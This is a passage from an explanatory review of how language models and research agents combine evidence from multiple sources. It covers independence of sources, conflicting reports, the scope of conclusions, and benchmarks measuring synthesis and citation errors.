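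Missing papers may explain more of the gap between the models' estimates and the human one than wrong values do. The human estimate is about 0.211 for all 100 papers in the original study and 0.290 for the 90 used here, so leaving out ten papers raised it by more than a third, and the models left out many more. Qwen3.6-27B came closest to the human result, with 0.295, but this may be luck, because it produced usable tables for only 48 of the 90 papers and its interval included zero.

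The researchers also helped the models by using the human records to decide which extracted results belonged to the same experiment. An automated system would have to do this matching itself.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Mistaken labels, missed units and overlooked papers arise before averaging begins. Failing to weight the results and averaging ratios without taking logarithms are mistakes in the averaging itself, and a tested program always avoids them. Counting a placebo group twice also distorts the average, but a program can prevent this only if the data show which comparisons share patients.

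This division is a good reason to automate, since an agent that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Code is also easy to rerun, so if a paper doesn't explain its "±", the writer can calculate the result under both readings and see whether the conclusion changes. Deeks and colleagues recommend such sensitivity analyses for any decision that might affect the result.

A complete AutoSynthesis run took about half an hour and cost around $1.50. Lu and colleagues estimate that a meta-analysis of 50 to 150 intercropping studies takes two to three years of a doctoral project. Even if a person spent several weeks checking every value AutoSynthesis extracted against its paper, the review would finish far sooner.

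The person should check the label of each number as well as its digits. In the example of studies A and B, a program that receives only "−2, 10, 100 people" cannot determine which formula applies. If it receives "mean change −2 points, standard deviation 10, 100 people, higher scores are worse", it can calculate the standard error correctly. A program that expects these labels can also stop and ask for one that is missing.

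## Reaching an overall conclusion from agreeing and conflicting sources

Suppose a model finds three articles reporting that a new drug shortens colds and a fourth reporting no effect. After matching the populations, periods and units, it still has to decide what the four articles show together. That takes three judgements: how many of the sources are independent, whether they really conflict, and how far the conclusion extends. If the three favourable articles are all based on one press release, the evidence is one source for an effect and one against. If the fourth article tested half the dose, it may not contradict the others. If all the patients were healthy adults, the articles support no conclusion about children.

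### Independent sources and copies

Two sources support a claim independently only if they have different evidence roots, meaning different original reports or datasets. Counting sources with the same root as independent support is false corroboration. For example, the Portuguese and Chinese reports of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users both took the figure from OpenAI. They are good evidence that OpenAI announced the figure, but they don't make it more likely that OpenAI counted correctly.

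Bayes' rule shows how much counting copies of one report as separate evidence can inflate a model's confidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%. Three copies of one report leave the probability at 80%, so a model that counts them separately will present the claim as almost certain when it has a one in five chance of being false.

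Independence also comes in degrees. Two teams may analyse the same survey in different ways, or two reporters may interview the same witness. If *n* equally precise estimates have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would be as informative as just under 2. Writers seldom know the correlation, but the calculation shows why a tenth article about the same press conference adds almost nothing.

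A source's root is where it got its support for a claim. Under the rules in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), two sources share a root if one reposts or paraphrases the other, if both rely on the same press release or dataset, or if both belong to one organization. They have different roots if each draws on its own interviews or measurements, even about the same event. Signs of a shared root include near-identical wording, the same specific numbers or quotations, and phrases such as "according to AP".

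A shared mistake is better evidence than identical numbers that two sources have a common origin. Writers working separately rarely make the same mistake, but independent sources that are both right will report the same numbers.

### How models respond to copies

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-identical version at another outlet. Most of these were news agency stories, articles shared between papers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching copies.

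The researchers then tested whether four models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports they were given, and asked the models whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
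|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false claims, so the results show how they count reports, whether or not the reports are correct. The two small models were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing two more copies of it, and a note that all three came from one source made no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost any claim supported by one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

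Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note, but inconsistently. One report persuaded it 64% of the time, while three copies with the note never did, although the evidence is the same. The forced choice between true and false may partly explain this. When Metales and colleagues also allowed "unsure", the model chose it for every claim that came with the note.

Rewording made copies harder to recognize. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports used different words, and still accepted 36% after reading that all three were rewrites of one story. The researchers' text-comparison software found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had rewritten. A search assistant that removes near-duplicates before answering will therefore still let through many sources that come from the same original.

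These are small or older models. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports that when models received several pieces of evidence in turn, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. This limits the error from counting copied sources more than once. But a model that discounts every additional source will also undervalue independent ones, so it still has to distinguish them from copies.

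### Real and apparent conflicts

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the writer checks what each figure covers. For example, one count of ChatGPT subscribers may include business plans while another leaves them out. Zhao and colleagues also do not count it as a conflict when one source is only more detailed, or when two sources describe the same fact in different words. A substantive conflict remains if sources contradict each other on a central fact, give clearly different numbers for the same thing, or reach opposite conclusions.

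Whether sources conflict can depend on the question. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. After two years, one large trial of a vaccine found 76% fewer cases (95% interval 70% to 81%) and another found 45% fewer (26% to 59%). Both trials found that the vaccine works, but the intervals don't overlap, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The pooled estimate is 64%, with an interval from 19% to 84%. A model can answer yes if asked whether the vaccine prevents cholera, but if asked how much protection it gives, the model should report both trials, because "64%" alone would hide the disagreement.

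The worst way to handle a conflict between sources is to blend their claims. If one source reports that a factory employs 400 people and another reports 600, neither supports "about 500". An answer that states only that "reports differ" is true but of little use, because the reader can't tell which source to believe. The answer should attribute each number to its source and, if possible, explain why they differ.

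When sources conflict, Zhao and colleagues allow a writer either to pick a side and give a good reason, or to leave the question open and say what evidence is missing. Their guidelines rank official documents first, followed by independent research institutions, the news media, companies and personal blogs. They also rank recent sources above older ones for facts that change quickly, and sources that confirm something directly above those that predict it.

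Such rankings work only as defaults. A company ranks low, but it may be the only source that can count its own users. A recent article may repeat an old figure, so the date the evidence was collected matters more than the publication date.

### Conclusions that are too broad or too narrow

A model can draw a conclusion that its sources do not support, even when they all agree. It may apply a finding about early-stage patients to all patients, present a regional fact as a global one, or report a forecast as something that has already happened. In medicine, it may mistake a successful trial for regulatory approval, or accelerated approval for full approval.

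Merging sources can also produce a conclusion broader than the evidence supports. Suppose one trial finds that an inhaler helps adults with mild asthma, and another finds that it helps children with severe asthma. A model might write that the inhaler "helps adults and children with mild or severe asthma". That sentence also covers children with mild asthma and adults with severe asthma, but neither trial included them. The error is easy to miss because each word in the sentence comes from one of the sources.

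The opposite mistake is to claim too little. If several independent trials agree, "some evidence suggests" understates what is known, and so does limiting the conclusion to one trial's patients when other trials covered a wider range. Excessive caution can also mislead readers, for example by making an established treatment look experimental, though they may object to it less than to overclaiming.

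The writer can avoid both errors by listing the groups and conditions that the sources cover and stating the conclusion only for those. Extending it further may be reasonable, as when a drug acts the same way in adults and teenagers, but the writer should present that step as an inference.

### Checking answers in six layers

Zhao and colleagues built the three judgements into a test called Cross-Source Evidence Grounding. A language model acting as judge reads a question, all the pages that a search returned, the answer and its citations. It works through six layers and stops at the first failure. It labels the answer with the number of the layer that failed, or with a 7 if the answer passes all six.

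The researchers applied the test to 256 real answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the answers had already passed an automatic correctness check.

| Layer | What the judge asks | Answers that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the main claim cite an existing, relevant page? | 23 |
| 2 | Do at least two cited pages support it? | 4 |
| 3 | Do those pages have at least two evidence roots? | 85 |
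| 4 | If the sources conflict, does the answer acknowledge it? | 32 |
| 5, sources agree | Is the conclusion neither too broad nor too narrow? | 9 |
| 5, sources conflict | Does the answer say which source takes which position? | 16 |
| 6 | Does the answer weigh the sources soundly? | 2 |
| – | Passed every layer | 85 |

Of the answers, 43.8% failed at or before the third layer. The most common failure was false corroboration, with 33.2% of answers citing several pages that all derived from one source. Another 33.2% passed every layer.

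The answers that failed the third layer had all passed the check for correctness. Three copies of one article can give the right year for an event, but citing all three makes the answer look better supported than it is. Sometimes there may be no second root, as with a company's own count of its users. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no truthful answer can score above 3 when all the support in the search results comes from one root. The 33.2% therefore includes some answers that used the available evidence as well as possible.

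The answers handled conflicting sources much worse than agreeing ones. Of the 144 answers that passed the third layer, 54 had sources that conflicted. Of those 54, 32 (59%) ignored the conflict and only 5 passed the remaining layers. Of the 90 answers whose sources agreed, 9 drew a conclusion that was too broad or too narrow. The true number of conflict and scope errors among all 256 answers could be considerably higher, because the other 112 had already failed an earlier layer and the judge never checked them for these errors.

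The data are mainly in Chinese and come from one service, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Other models had similar trouble when they wrote new answers from the same pages. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, failed by the third layer 52% of the time, and OpenAI's older GPT-OSS-120B did so 84% of the time. These rates include incorrect answers, which Yuanbao's 43.8% excludes, so they aren't directly comparable.

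### Training a judge and a writer

Using a large model to check every answer at six layers is expensive, so the researchers trained a small one, Qwen3-4B, to judge the answers. They took real questions and search results, added documents where necessary to create a duplicate or a conflict, and rewrote the answers so that each would fail at a chosen layer or pass them all. After human experts reviewed the cases, 1,160 remained as a test set. Training raised the small model's accuracy at giving the exact label from 38.3% to 83.9%. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but generated about six times as much text per judgement.

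The trained judge may be less accurate on ordinary answers. It learned from cases built in the same way as the test cases, and the experts had removed 332 of 1,718 candidates, about a fifth, because they disagreed with the verdicts of the models that checked them. With that much disagreement, some of the distinctions must be hard to draw. The trained judge was weakest at deciding whether a conclusion was too broad or too narrow, scoring 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.98 for deciding whether an answer had attributed a conflict properly.

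Zhao and colleagues then used the judge's labels to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions, the mean label from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Most of the rise in the mean label came from answers that began to cite sources properly. Before training, 186 of the 512 answers lacked a valid citation for their main claim, and afterwards 20 did. Among answers that cited at least two supporting pages, the mean label rose only from 4.16 to 4.34. The share of these answers whose pages all traced back to one root fell from 43% to 35%. Among the rest, the share that ignored a conflict fell from 39% to 35%. The groups before and after training contain different questions, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model improved much more at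 citing sources than at merging them. The experiment doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, since the training rewarded only grounding.

### Early tests of summaries as averages

Researchers had asked a simpler version of the question a few years earlier. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, proposed that a summary of many opinions or trials should reflect their weighted mean:

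*G*(*Z*ᵢ) = (1/|*X*ᵢ|) · Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

Here *X*ᵢ is the set of documents about film or treatment *i*, *z*ᵢⱼ is the position of document *j*, such as how positive a review is, and *α*ᵢⱼ is its weight. The result is a weighted mean if the weights average 1. Four equally weighted reviews that score a film 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.55, but so do four reviews that each score it 0.55, so a good summary should also indicate how much the critics disagreed.

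The first test used 9,095 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A program estimated how positive each summary was, and the researchers compared this with the site's score for the film. The estimates for GPT-4's summaries had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores, compared with 0.84 for summaries written by the site's staff. The other models ranged from 0.44 to 0.79.

That doesn't prove that GPT-4 summarized better than people. Its summaries were about four times as long, which may have made their tone easier to measure. A constant bias also doesn't lower a correlation, so a model that made every film sound slightly too good could still score a perfect 1. And the site's score is the share of reviews that are positive, not how positive they are on average, so a film that every critic mildly likes gets 100%.

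The second test used about 2,600 Cochrane reviews to check whether each summary agreed with the pooled result on whether the treatment had a statistically significant effect. As measured by another program, GPT-4's summaries agreed 64% of the time and the human ones 69%. But only about a third of the reviews found a significant effect, so a system that always reported no significant effect would have been right about two-thirds of the time. On a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, GPT-4 scored slightly higher (0.63 against 0.58), but the test is too crude to show which was better.

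When DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the input documents, the tone of the film summaries changed, and some medical summaries switched between reporting an effect and reporting none, even though the order should make no difference. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the order than most of the other models.

The models reacted too little, however, when the balance of opinion changed. The researchers took films with mixed reviews and deleted a growing share of the positive or negative ones. The summaries often kept their original tone until most of the reviews on one side were gone, and GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.68. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that the models remembered the original summaries from training. If so, GPT-4 was partly describing a film's reputation instead of the reviews it was given, and memory also contributed to its 0.90 in the first test.

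The researchers had each model write five summaries and kept the one whose tone was closest to the estimated average of the inputs. This raised GPT-4's correlation from 0.90 to 0.92 and that of PRIMERA, a much smaller model, from 0.78 to 0.88. For medical summaries, the system could also decline to answer if no summary fitted.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4o, list the points that two to ten documents made about a topic. Up to 45% of the points in summaries of news articles, and up to 75% in summaries of conversations, matched nothing on the list of expected points. The paper calls these hallucinations, but few were invented. The researchers read more than 700 points themselves and found that most of the errors were too general to be informative or broke the instructions, for instance by straying from the topic. Fabrications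 made up at most 9% of the errors in the news summaries. The automatic grading also compared points one to one, so it sometimes penalized a model for correctly merging two of them.

The researchers asked the models to include only points that several documents shared, on the grounds that these are more trustworthy. In summaries of two news articles, roughly 60% to 67% of the errors were points that appeared in only one article but that the models presented as shared by both. The models also sometimes turned one person's opinion into a general claim.

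The newest model in either study dates from 2024, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiments that shuffle documents or change their balance remain useful, because anyone can repeat them on a new model without needing a correct answer for comparison.

### Conclusions that no single study supports

Judging each source separately and then going with the majority can give the wrong answer even if every judgement is right. Suppose four trials each find that a drug lowers a symptom score by 3 points more than a placebo, with a standard error of 2. Each trial's 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so none of them rules out that the drug does nothing. Pooling the trials with inverse-variance weighting reduces the standard error to 2/√4 = 1 and narrows the interval to between 1 and 5. Together the trials show an effect, provided that they are four separate trials and not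 one trial reported four times. A model that only counts how many trials found a significant effect will find none and conclude that the drug doesn't work.

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models reach the same conclusions as experts who pooled the evidence. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and the model gets the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind the review's conclusion. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient. The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right, and GPT-4.1 came second with 60.4%. Every model got the same 53 questions wrong.

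Accuracy depended heavily on how many of the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review and 41% when none did. Other models showed the same trend.

The way the researchers measured agreement exaggerates the gap for DeepSeek V3. They had the same model answer each question from one study at a time, and counted a study as agreeing if the answer matched the review's. When a question has only one study, this is almost the same as asking the model twice, so high agreement just means the model was right the first time. The 41% is also better than it looks, because it includes cases where the model reached the review's conclusion even though no single study had led it there.

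One question that every model got wrong was whether draining the surgical area affects how often lymphocysts (pockets of lymph fluid) form soon afterwards. One of the two studies found more complications with drainage but less free fluid in the abdomen, and the other found no significant difference in lymphocysts. The review pooled the two and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 described the findings as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect" without trying to combine the numbers.

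It is debatable whether that answer is wrong. The benchmark labels both "no difference" and "no significant difference" as "no difference". But a result may lack significance only because the studies were too small to detect a difference, in which case "uncertain effect" is the more careful answer. The models often confused these two categories, and some of those errors may be due to the labels. In other cases the models were clearly too confident, rarely answering "uncertain effect" even when the reviewers had said that the evidence was too weak for a conclusion.

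Merging was only part of the difficulty, because no model reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't reliably improve accuracy, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's by nearly 20%.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had models write conclusions instead of choosing from a list. They gave each model the titles of 81 published meta-analyses and, in some versions of the test, abstracts of the underlying studies. Three language models then scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the best score, 3.17. The paper's abstract says the model was given all the right study abstracts for that score, but according to its results the model had to find them among 25,000. When given the right abstracts, it scored 3.16, so having to search did not measurably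 lower its score.

Gemini's lead over the other models may be partly due to how the researchers chose the meta-analyses. They kept only those whose conclusions Gemini 2.5 Flash judged possible to infer from the abstracts. The scores for individual conclusions are also imprecise. The average score from the language models grading a conclusion often differed from the human graders' average by a point or more, although the two were close when averaged across conclusions.

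Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models would probably score higher. But a higher score on MedMeta wouldn't necessarily mean that a model merges sources better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 when it had only the title and reasoned from memory, and reading the right abstracts added only 0.26 points. A test of how well a model combines sources needs conclusions that the model can't guess from the topic.

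## Writing long reports from many sources

Most of the examples so far combine two or three figures. An agent writing a market report may open fifty pages, copy several hundred figures into its notes and work from those notes. It could put any of those figures in the wrong place. The number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of figures, since 10 figures form 45 pairs and 100 figures form 4,950. A mistake in an early note can also end up in every calculation and paragraph that relies on that note.

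Researchers published several tests of writing long reports from many sources in 2026. Scores on some of these tests also depend on whether the agent found the right pages, so a low score may be weak evidence of how well the agent combines them.

### Correct numbers in the wrong place

Suppose an agent correctly reads that company A has revenue of $50 million and company B has $30 million, but swaps the two figures in its table. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mapping error. The benchmark's 94 tasks come from the real business of seven companies, and 22 of them are in finance and investment. In finance tasks that draw on several documents, the paper reports mapping error rates of about 5% with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% with more than 100.

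These percentages come from an analysis of about 130 results across all the benchmark's fields, so the finance tasks are only part of a small sample. The paper gives no counts and doesn't explain its counting method. It is also unclear whether 25% is a share of the values or of the tables.

If it is a share of the values, a table of 100 has about 25 wrong cells, a table of 20 has one, and agents place each value less reliably as tables grow. If it is the share of tables with at least one misplaced value, agents may be no less reliable with large tables. When an agent misplaces each value with probability *p*, independently of the others, a table of *n* values contains at least one error with this probability:

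1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.26%, that is 5% for 20 values and 23% for 100, close to the reported figures. The paper's wording fits the first reading better, but the second reading would require only that larger tables contain more values that could be wrong.

A mapping error starts with a correctly read number, so this finding separates errors in placing a number from errors in finding it, which AlphaEval's overall scores (the best was 64 out of 100) don't do. A high error rate isn't inevitable, because some agents running in OpenAI's Codex got nearly perfect scores on extracting financial data. The models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest.

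In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Microsoft researchers Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with company filings. They asked three chatbots 120 expert questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, split the reference answers into 5,414 short claims, and checked how many of these each chatbot's answers contained. Among the standard versions, GPT-5.5 did best, with 59% of the claims, and more reasoning time made almost no difference.

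The researchers examined the failures and found that some models "drop or mix up values across filings". They give no count, and in their only example a model dropped values, writing "N/A" for the previous year's figures although the filing stated them. The benchmark is therefore only weak evidence of how often models mix up values between filings.

For nearly all the questions, the chatbots received the files and could not search the web, so failed searches can't explain the low scores. But the benchmark doesn't isolate synthesis, because a chatbot could also lose points by failing to read a file, making an arithmetic mistake or ignoring a formula in the question.

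### Writing from summaries

An accurate summary can still leave out details that an agent needs later. Suppose an agent summarizes the annual reports of 20 companies, and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the qualifier that shows what the revenue figure covers. If the agent compares two companies, it has both qualifiers about 90% of the time (0.95²). If it ranks all 20, it has every qualifier only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A second round of summaries with the same loss rate would lower that to 13%.

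*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested writing from summaries on a large scale. The researchers gave models the papers cited in each of 96 published research surveys, mostly in computer science, and asked them to write their own surveys. Because the researchers supplied the sources, no model could fail by searching badly.

The papers for one survey often contain more than a million words, so the system first summarized each paper. In the simpler version, the model wrote the whole survey in one pass from the summaries. In the other version, it made a plan, reread the most important papers for each section in full, took notes and wrote the sections in turn. Another model checked each survey against a list of about 200 points and marked each one as correct, incorrect or missing.

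| Model | Overall score, one pass | Overall score, several steps | Mentioned points that were correct, one pass | Mentioned points that were correct, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 35.5 | 79.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 79.8% | 91.4% |

The overall scores are low mainly because the models left things out. Writing in one pass, GPT-5.2 got 26% of the points right, got 4% wrong, and omitted the other 70%. Many of those omissions may be harmless, since two experts surveying the same field would also choose different details.

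Errors among the points GPT-5.2 mentioned fell from about 15% to 5% when it worked in several steps. Rereading the papers may have restored details that the summaries had lost. But the plan and the section-by-section writing could also have helped, and the researchers didn't test these changes separately. They also didn't measure lost qualifiers.

Working in several steps didn't help with everything. GPT-5.2's score for producing requested tables and categories fell from 36.1 to 26.2. In some runs, the model failed to write out the full text in the final polishing step, but even on the 59 surveys where it did write the full text, the score was only 28.4.

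DeepSynth-Eval comes closest to testing consolidation alone, but many points on its checklists concern a single paper, such as how one method trains a small model. A wrong answer on one of these may come from misreading that paper rather than from merging sources.

### Finding the data as well

DeepSynth is a separate benchmark despite its similar name, and the agents tested on it have to find their own data. For *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026) had experts write its 120 tasks, which are based mainly on official statistics. In one task, agents must identify which countries outside the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN sent at least 95% as many visitors to Singapore in 2023 as in 2019, and whether those visitors came for business or tourism.

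When the benchmark came out in February 2026, the highest F1 score was only 8.97 out of 100, from OpenAI's o3-deep-research. GPT-5.2-Pro scored 8.70 without an agent's tools, but that score is almost no evidence about synthesis, because a model that can't fetch the statistics has nothing to merge.

The F1 score is also strict, since an answer can lose points for writing "United States" where the key has "U.S.". Another model scored the answers more leniently and gave o3-deep-research 17.5%. That score may be too lenient, since in the researchers' example it gives full marks to an answer of 3.6 for India when the correct figure is 4.5.

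Paul and colleagues examined 32 tasks that one agent, OWL with GPT-4.1, had got wrong to find out why it failed. In 15 of them the agent failed to reach the right source, and in 16 it drew a wrong conclusion from the right information. Some tasks had more than one problem. The researchers call the second group synthesis errors, but their category also covers faulty reasoning about a single table. The sample is small and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the analysis does not establish that half of all failures come from merging.

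Agents also had trouble working out what to combine. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the steps of a solution without the intermediate answers, its F1 score rose from 3.46 to 9.36. Another agent using the same model improved from 3.75 to 10.50.

### Early mistakes that spread

A wrong merge does more damage if the agent makes it before the main analysis, because later steps can follow sensibly from it and still be wrong. In AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues describe agents that placed a company in the wrong industry and then estimated the wrong market's size, chose the wrong firms for comparison and analysed the wrong competitors.

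The same thing can happen with a single number. In the Office benchmark, a model divided a company's cash flow of $945 million by the wrong revenue figure, $16 billion instead of the $1.76 billion the question called for, and got $0.06 per dollar of revenue instead of $0.54. Any later comparison that used this ratio would also be wrong, even with perfect arithmetic. Shaik and colleagues note that one such mistake can make several claims fail, so failed claims can far outnumber separate mistakes.

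Paul and colleagues tried to measure how errors spread by scoring each step of 40 DeepSynth tasks. After a failed step, the next one also failed 91% to 100% of the time, which they attribute mainly to failed retrieval early on. But no step averaged more than 12.4 out of 100, so a step was likely to fail whatever came before it. Showing that one failure caused the next would require comparing steps that follow a failure with steps that follow a success. The final answers scored 17 to 20, higher than any step's average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early failures ruin everything after them.

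In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific links between errors. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions chosen or built because they tend to provoke hallucinations. They reconstructed the visible work of six research agents, including Google's, OpenAI's and Perplexity's, and split it into single claims and planned actions. They checked the claims against the pages each agent had retrieved, then looked for actions that relied on an earlier unsupported claim.

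Between 22% and 32% of claims lacked support or cited the wrong page, but only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. The second range covers five agents, because Grok didn't show its plans. Errors therefore seem to spread rarely into planned actions, even on questions designed to cause trouble. The rate could still miss much of the damage to the report, because it counts actions such as a new search but not bad notes that an agent copies straight into its conclusion.

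For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the work. Zhan and colleagues see this as a sign that early mistakes cascade, but we would expect a similar figure simply because early errors have more time to spread. If errors were spread evenly through the work and paired at random, the earlier error in each pair would fall in the first third 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of the time. The result is therefore no evidence that these agents make unusually harmful mistakes at the start. Correcting a mistake early still protects more of the later work.

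DeepHalluBench separates unsupported claims from failed searches better than DeepSynth does, because it compares each claim with the pages the agent had. But it doesn't isolate synthesis errors, because its unsupported claims include inventions and misreadings as well as bad merges, and it doesn't count these separately.

### Searching deeper

An agent that reads more pages should have better evidence, but it also has more facts to keep apart. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested how citation quality changes as agents search more. They had 14 models write reports with citations, then checked whether each link worked, whether the cited page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

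For the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of pages supported the sentence citing them. In a test of two of the models, this share fell when the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150. It fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%.

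Onweller and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to mix up facts when they have more passages to combine. In one example from the AlphaEval benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right AI paper but credited it to Tsinghua University and ByteDance instead of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, probably because it took the names from another paper in the search results. Confusion of this kind accounted for about 10% of failures in the benchmark's technology research tasks.

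The citation audit can't show that mixing caused the decline, because it checks each sentence against each cited page separately. A derived claim, such as ChatGPT's growth from one year to the next, can fail both checks even though the two cited pages together support it. If deeper searches lead agents to write more such claims, the score falls even when the claims are correct.

The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that writes long passages with one citation can therefore lose points for sentences that the citation wasn't meant to support. These two features may explain part of the decline, but they are unlikely to explain all of the fall to 17%.

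The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper mentions, because success rates such as 16.7% and 83.3% are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30. The audit rules out dead links and irrelevant pages as the main problem, but it doesn't isolate synthesis, since an invented fact, a misread page and a sound conclusion from two pages can all fail in the same way.

Another possible reason for the decline is that agents give less weight to what they find later. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used fewer passages from the later stages of their research, even when those passages were more relevant. If an agent finds a correction late in its search, the report may still contain the old figure.

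The agents in DeepHalluBench also seemed to prefer information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Such a preference would encourage false corroboration and could lead agents to overlook a qualifier that appears only in the original announcement. However, the true preference may be weaker, because a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, which gives large groups more chances to count.

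### No error rate for everyday use

None of these studies shows how often ordinary reports contain synthesis errors. The questions in DeepHalluBench were chosen because they cause hallucinations, and experts spent an average of five and a half hours creating each DeepSynth task. Comparing three vacuum cleaners is a much easier job for an agent. But everyday requests can be vague and the web pages unreliable, so an easier topic doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

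The percentages also count different things, including values or tables, checklist points, planned actions, and pairs of sentences and pages, so averaging them into an overall error rate would be a synthesis error.

A single error rate for whole reports would be meaningful only for reports of a given length. If 1% of statements contained a synthesis error, independently of one another, an answer with 10 statements would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a report with 200 statements would have an 87% chance. A model could make several times fewer errors per statement and still put an error in many of its long reports.

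The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Shaik and colleagues tested in April and May 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the low scores should not be taken as the limits of current models. To estimate the current rate of bad merges, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary requests and a record of the pages each agent read. They would need to compare the merged statements with those pages taken together, and count bad merges separately from invented claims, misreadings and failed searches.

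## What checks of single sources and single claims can catch

Most tools for checking AI-written reports test one source or one sentence at a time. They catch many mistakes, but they can miss a synthesis error because every source is correct and every sentence has some support.

### Four ways to check a report

A reviewer can check a report in four ways:

- Source check: is each source reliable?
- Citation check: does each sentence match the source it cites?
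- Joint check: does each sentence follow from all the sources together?
- Whole-text check: are the sentences consistent with one another, and will readers understand them correctly?

Citation checks and joint checks work claim by claim, whereas a whole-text check is set-level, meaning it tests a group of statements together.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a source check in which a language model searches the web for each retrieved document's central claim and decides whether the claim is real or unsupported. Such a check might catch Fortune's count of 800 million ChatGPT users in April 2025, but it can't catch a synthesis error, because the sources being merged are correct.

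Citation checks catch many ordinary mistakes. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an AI-written report gave February 2024 as the end of a UK competition inquiry into Amazon, but the government page it cited gives 3 November. Some software can also compare numbers across units. The claim checker in *ScientistOne* (2026) recognizes that a percentage and a fraction, or a time in seconds and one in milliseconds, may be the same value.

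Published error rates for citations vary widely. *Deep FinResearch Bench* reports that readers can't verify 10% to 20% of claims from their citations, while *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an audit in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% between systems. These figures come from different reports and different checkers, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) points out that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the checker as well as on the text.

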